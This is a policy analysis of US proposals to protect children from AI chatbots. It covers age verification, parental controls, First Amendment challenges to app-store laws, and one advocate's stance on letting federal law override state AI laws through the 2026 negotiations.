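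ITIF prefers a "child flag," a setting that parents could turn on in a child's phone or computer. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, and adults would not have to prove their age. This is better for privacy than the App Store Accountability Act and would also work in a browser, but it would protect only children whose parents turned it on.

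The CHATBOT Act avoids mandatory age checks and limits how companies use any data they collect to comply. But as introduced, it reduces children's privacy by giving parents monitoring tools and the full record of a child's conversations, whether the child is 8 or 17. ITIF warns that teenagers ask chatbots about sexuality, health and relationships because they can't safely raise these subjects at home, and that some parents do not have their child's interests at heart. On the other hand, A.F. learned what chatbots had written to her son only by finding the messages on his phone. Crisis alerts, which the August amendments require for family accounts, would meet much of the safety need without giving parents every conversation.

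### Free speech

The outcome of a constitutional challenge usually depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used the intermediate test when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), so the SCREEN Act is fairly likely to survive a challenge. Outside obscenity cases, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

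The app store law is the harder case, because app stores carry newspapers, Bibles and games as well as AI companions. On December 23, 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's version before it took effect. He applied strict scrutiny and wrote that the law "prohibits minors from participating in the democratic exchange of views online," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before selling a minor a book.

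Texas appealed, and on June 4, 2026 the Fifth Circuit let the law take effect while the case continued (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). Two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user provides personal data in exchange. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny at most, and they thought the law would probably survive it. They also pointed out that minors who download apps accept terms of service, including arbitration clauses that no child can understand. Schweppe had raised the same problem at the FTC workshop a year earlier. The third judge joined the order but not the two judges' reasoning.

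The Supreme Court declined to intervene on July 6, in one-sentence orders that did not settle whether the law is constitutional. CCIA (2026) expected a full appeal hearing in August, and no final ruling appears to have followed. In *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that the appeals court was wrong to treat app stores as engaged solely in commercial speech. This is a good objection, because selling a video game is also a commercial transaction, yet the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in 2011 when it struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. Texas can answer that its law, unlike California's, applies to nearly all apps regardless of content.

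A law requiring parental consent for chatbots would probably face the same dispute, since children use chatbots for schoolwork and news as well as for romance. It would also raise the question, left open in the Garcia case, of whether a chatbot's output is speech. A ban on companions would affect fewer products, but teenagers could not lawfully use them even with a parent's permission. ITIF says such bans also restrict adults who cannot verify their age or do not want to give up their anonymity.

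### Evasion and inattentive parents

ITIF points out that children can get around time limits by opening several accounts or borrowing a parent's, and that they often evade bans. Schweppe answered a similar objection about pornography sites by saying that underage drinking doesn't invalidate the drinking age. That is true, but a 15-year-old needs a fake ID or a willing adult to buy beer, while opening a second chatbot account may take only a minute. Age checks will do more for an 11-year-old who would never look for a workaround than for a determined 15-year-old.

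Parental controls also work only if parents use them, and parents who don't know their child has a companion have little reason to. The CHATBOT Act deals with this better than a settings menu would. If the company knows that a user is a teenager and the parent ignores the request for consent, the teenager gets no account. If the parent consents and does nothing more, the protective settings stay locked. But if a parent sets up a family account and then relaxes every control, the child would have little protection beyond the August duties on obscenity and suicide.

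ITIF considers the bill's time limits unnecessary because most platforms already offer them. That suggests compliance costs would be low, but a child may be using one of the platforms that don't offer them. Nobody yet knows how many parents would use the new accounts. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report on that within two years after the law takes effect.

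## Would he let federal law override state laws that protect children from AI?

Schweppe would let federal law override state laws that protect children from AI if Congress replaced them with federal protections that he considers good enough. He set out this bargain in his March 2026 essay and described a stricter version of it to Politico in June. He has said very little about which state laws he would give up.

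### The March essay

The essay begins with the AI moratorium proposed in 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years. The House passed a ten-year version on May 22, 2025, as part of President Trump's budget bill, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

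Schweppe calls the argument for the moratorium "fairly sound." He writes that the United States has an interest in beating China at AI and that fifty sets of state rules would overwhelm start-ups with compliance costs. He also doesn't want to hand control of AI to "left-wing whack jobs in California." His concern about California has some basis, because a company may find it easier to follow that state's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for it. But a moratorium would also block laws that Republican legislatures wrote.

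His objection to the argument was that voters want some regulation of AI, above all to protect children. He cites an OnMessage poll in which 81 percent of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI and 10 percent thought companies should innovate without restrictions. A federal law that gave voters those guardrails would fully meet his objection, because he doesn't argue that states have a right to make these laws or that any state law has kept a child safe.

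The poll can't show that voters would accept such a swap. *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids from AI Threats* (The Daily Signal, 2026) describes the guardrails as ones "to protect consumers and children," and the reported results don't separate federal rules from state ones. The poll also came from Schweppe's own side. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition that includes APP, released it, and APP commissioned the Cygnal poll on age verification that he cites in the same essay (Mitchell, 2026, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*). A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, another conservative group, included a more direct question about preemption. *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025) reports that voters opposed putting preemption in the defense bill by three to one.

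Schweppe then turns to the White House framework of March 20, which he calls "one big, beautiful federal standard." It makes recommendations to Congress under seven headings, the first on protecting children and the last on preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws. Schweppe had posted a message of support that interpreted the framework as including age verification. He points out that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, shared the post, and concludes, "Age verification is in." A repost is weak evidence of what a bill will contain, and Schweppe acknowledges that the substance was still under negotiation.

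He was willing to let federal law override state AI laws in exchange for the two age-verification bills, one for pornography sites and one for app stores, and some protection for children who use chatbots. States could therefore lose their AI laws largely in return for federal rules that aren't about AI.

### Whether his position moved

Schweppe doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium while Congress was fighting over it in 2025. He worked at the FTC during both attempts to pass it, and an agency official would have had good reason to stay out of a dispute between the president and much of the conservative movement, so his silence isn't evidence of whether he agreed with the moratorium's opponents at the time.

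His terms became stricter between March and June 2026. After a White House meeting on June 8, he said the advocates there felt that the administration's proposal would override most state rules on children and technology. *White House's new push to block state AI laws* paraphrases him as saying they would support it only if strong federal regulations "on the same topics" replaced those rules. By that standard, an app store law would not make up for losing a state chatbot law. The advocates' request for the GUARD Act or another chatbot rule was also more specific than his demand in March. But he was describing how the group felt, so this is only indirect evidence of the minimum he would accept himself.

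He doesn't appear to have endorsed any state AI law by name. The state law he has defended at length is Texas's age check for pornography sites.

### Which state laws would survive

The framework advises Congress not to preempt states' "generally applicable laws protecting children." Its example is a ban on child sexual abuse material, which a state could still enforce when AI generated the images. Lawfare notes that "general applicability" is a legal term that can describe laws that cover a field without deliberately targeting it. If the White House meant the term this way, states could apply their ordinary child-protection laws to AI but might lose the laws they wrote specifically for it.

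The example fits this narrow reading, since a ban on abuse images applies whether they are made with a camera or a chatbot. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had left states more room, telling officials drafting the recommendations not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety. Schweppe quotes the narrower clause in his essay without discussing it. He writes that some of the framework's language might be open to quibbles, but that he won't be the one to make them.

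California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, would be at risk of being overridden under the narrow reading. As enacted in 2025, it requires a company to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and referring suicidal users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to have sex. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties all apply specifically to chatbots, so the law is not generally applicable in Lawfare's sense.

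Texas has the same problem with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans AI systems developed with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material and systems intended to incite suicide or self-harm. Its drafters consulted more than 250 industry leaders, David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation said in Adams (2025), *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*. The Act is far from the excessive Californian regulation that Schweppe worries about, but it is still an AI law. Texas would lose less than California, however, because its general criminal law already covers abuse images and proving that a chatbot company intended a suicide would be close to impossible.

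A second Texas law, the SCOPE Act, has a better chance of surviving federal preemption because it regulates online services rather than AI. It requires those services to shield minors from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or sexual exploitation, though a federal judge blocked that requirement in 2024. But the act covers services where users interact socially with one another, so it may not cover a companion chatbot that talks with one child at a time.

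A federal replacement could restore much of what California would lose. The CHATBOT Act, as a Senate committee amended it in August 2026, contains duties on suicide and crisis referrals similar to those in California's SB 243, and gives parents controls that SB 243 lacks. But it relies on the FTC and state attorneys general for enforcement, while SB 243 lets families sue. Whether it is a strong replacement depends on how much one trusts the FTC to act, and Schweppe, who used to work there, probably trusts it more than most.

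The administration's dealings with the states give reason to doubt that it would read an exemption generously. In early 2026 it wanted states to hold off on AI laws in almost all cases until a federal framework passed, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). It sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety (Axios, *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cited similar pressure in Utah and Florida when it wrote that the framework's exemptions for children "should not be believed." That goes too far, because Congress will write the exemptions and courts will interpret them. But the Utah letter shows that the White House was willing to oppose a child-safety bill that also regulated AI.

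### The arguments over a trade

Supporters of a single standard disagree about whether preemption should wait for a national framework. In January 2026, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to preempt some state laws temporarily while it developed one. This would leave a period in which neither level of government had rules. By March, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus that there should be no preemption without a national framework. Schweppe's position is close to this one.

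Their main argument is that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies, but this argument is weaker for child safety than for most AI rules. A start-up that builds a crisis referral for California can switch it on in every state. Companies have more trouble when states make incompatible demands, for instance if one required them to show parents a teenager's conversations and another forbade it. Definitions and age limits can also differ, and a small company has to pay a lawyer to check them all. Lance Christensen of the California Policy Center told Adams that he also worried about large AI companies using particular states' regulations to crush competitors.

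Many conservatives who want both a federal standard and child protection object to putting them in one bill. Toscano and Hayden, of the Institute for Family Studies, argued in November 2025 that Congress should handle the two separately and in the open. They wrote that combining them gave the industry leverage to weaken the children's bills while it sought to strip states of power over AI. They accepted that narrow preemption might be appropriate in its own bill. ITIF disagrees with them about much else but also wanted the issues handled separately, as the title of *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) suggests.

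The reply is that child-safety bills don't pass as standalone bills. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in 2024, and the House never voted on it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* that Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI campaigns for the industry's side, said that including protections for children was the only way to win child-safety advocates' support for preemption. If he is right, advocates like Schweppe have bargaining power, but they can use it only once, because a federal statute that overrides the states is hard to repeal and chatbots will change faster than Congress amends its laws.

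In *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), a Daily Signal op-ed, technology lawyer Joel Thayer argues that "broader preemption demands broader federal protections." Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies similarly told Mitchell that preemption must never reach further than the protections in the same bill. Schweppe's "same topics" test from June is much the same. His March terms would have failed that test unless the chatbot provisions turned out to be substantial.

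Critics also object that the framework is too lenient on companies. It advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, and Mitchell reports that many child-safety advocates complained that it put the duty of care on parents instead of technology companies. The advice on liability concerns standards Congress might create, so it wouldn't by itself end suits like Megan Garcia's against Character Technologies. Her claims rested on product liability and negligence, which are generally applicable law. A claim under SB 243 would be much more vulnerable to federal preemption.

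### APP and the Alliance for a Better Future

On March 23, three days after the framework appeared, a coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future started a campaign for stronger AI safeguards. APP is one of nine organizations with a representative on its policy council, according to the group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*. The group planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026. The Daily Signal reported that the group would fight for child-safety rules in state and national legislation and hoped to counter technology companies' efforts to eliminate state protections.

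Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused those companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while "eliminating state protections," in a statement quoted in Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Two weeks later, she called the framework "an excellent start" and said she wanted the final version to include the GUARD Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. That seems closer to the position of Schweppe, who was urging everyone to make deals in the same month as her first statement.

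So APP's membership commits it to campaign for strong safeguards at both the state and federal levels, but there is no sign that it has pledged to oppose all preemption. APP would find it awkward to back a bill that overrode state chatbot laws and put little in their place, but much less awkward if the bill included a strong federal chatbot rule.

### From the June offer to the new Congress

In June the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn to preempt some state AI laws in return for supporting her priorities, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Those priorities included age verification; the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable steps against harms from their design; and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI replicas of people. Blackburn was a natural partner but a risky one, because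 in 2025 she had negotiated a shorter, narrower moratorium on state AI laws and withdrawn her support a day later, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.

Her office said the package would block state laws only on the subjects it covered. But if federal law took over the whole subject of chatbots, California could not add requirements such as crisis referrals or its three-hour reminders, even if the federal rule proved too weak. It could add them if federal law only set a minimum.

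The White House's outline for the advocates at the June 8 meeting apparently went further. Mitchell's sources said it would preempt all state social media protections, such as parental consent rules, and state versions of the GUARD Act. The federal GUARD Act was not part of the core package that Schweppe described. On those terms, states would have lost their bans on companions for minors without a federal ban to replace them, which is the outcome the "same topics" test is meant to prevent. Schweppe thought officials were "receptive" to adding chatbot rules. The White House said it had no position on the proposals and that nobody had agreed to anything.

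Within weeks the talks were in trouble. The House and Senate were far apart, and factions in the White House disagreed about how much state law to preempt, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Schweppe had asked whether Democrats would vote for any package with preemption and whether Republicans would support one without it. "I don't know the answer to those questions," he said.

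On June 29, the House passed the KIDS Act with votes from both parties. An earlier draft would have made federal rules the national standard. Children and Screens' *Policy Update July 2026* (2026) says the revised text lets states go further and overrides only state laws that conflict with the federal rules or fall short of them. Some Democratic senators still objected. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell said the language would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies, and that Richard Blumenthal wanted no preemption in the bill at all.

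The larger trade does not appear to have become law by early December. In November's elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, a preemption bill will need their leaders' consent to reach a vote. Democrats will still need a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump can veto what they pass. Schweppe's bargain remains possible, but he would have to make it with Democrats, who have been more suspicious of preemption than his own party.

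States are likely to keep legislating in the meantime. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. More state laws would strengthen the companies' complaint about a patchwork of rules, and perhaps make them willing to concede more in exchange for a federal standard.
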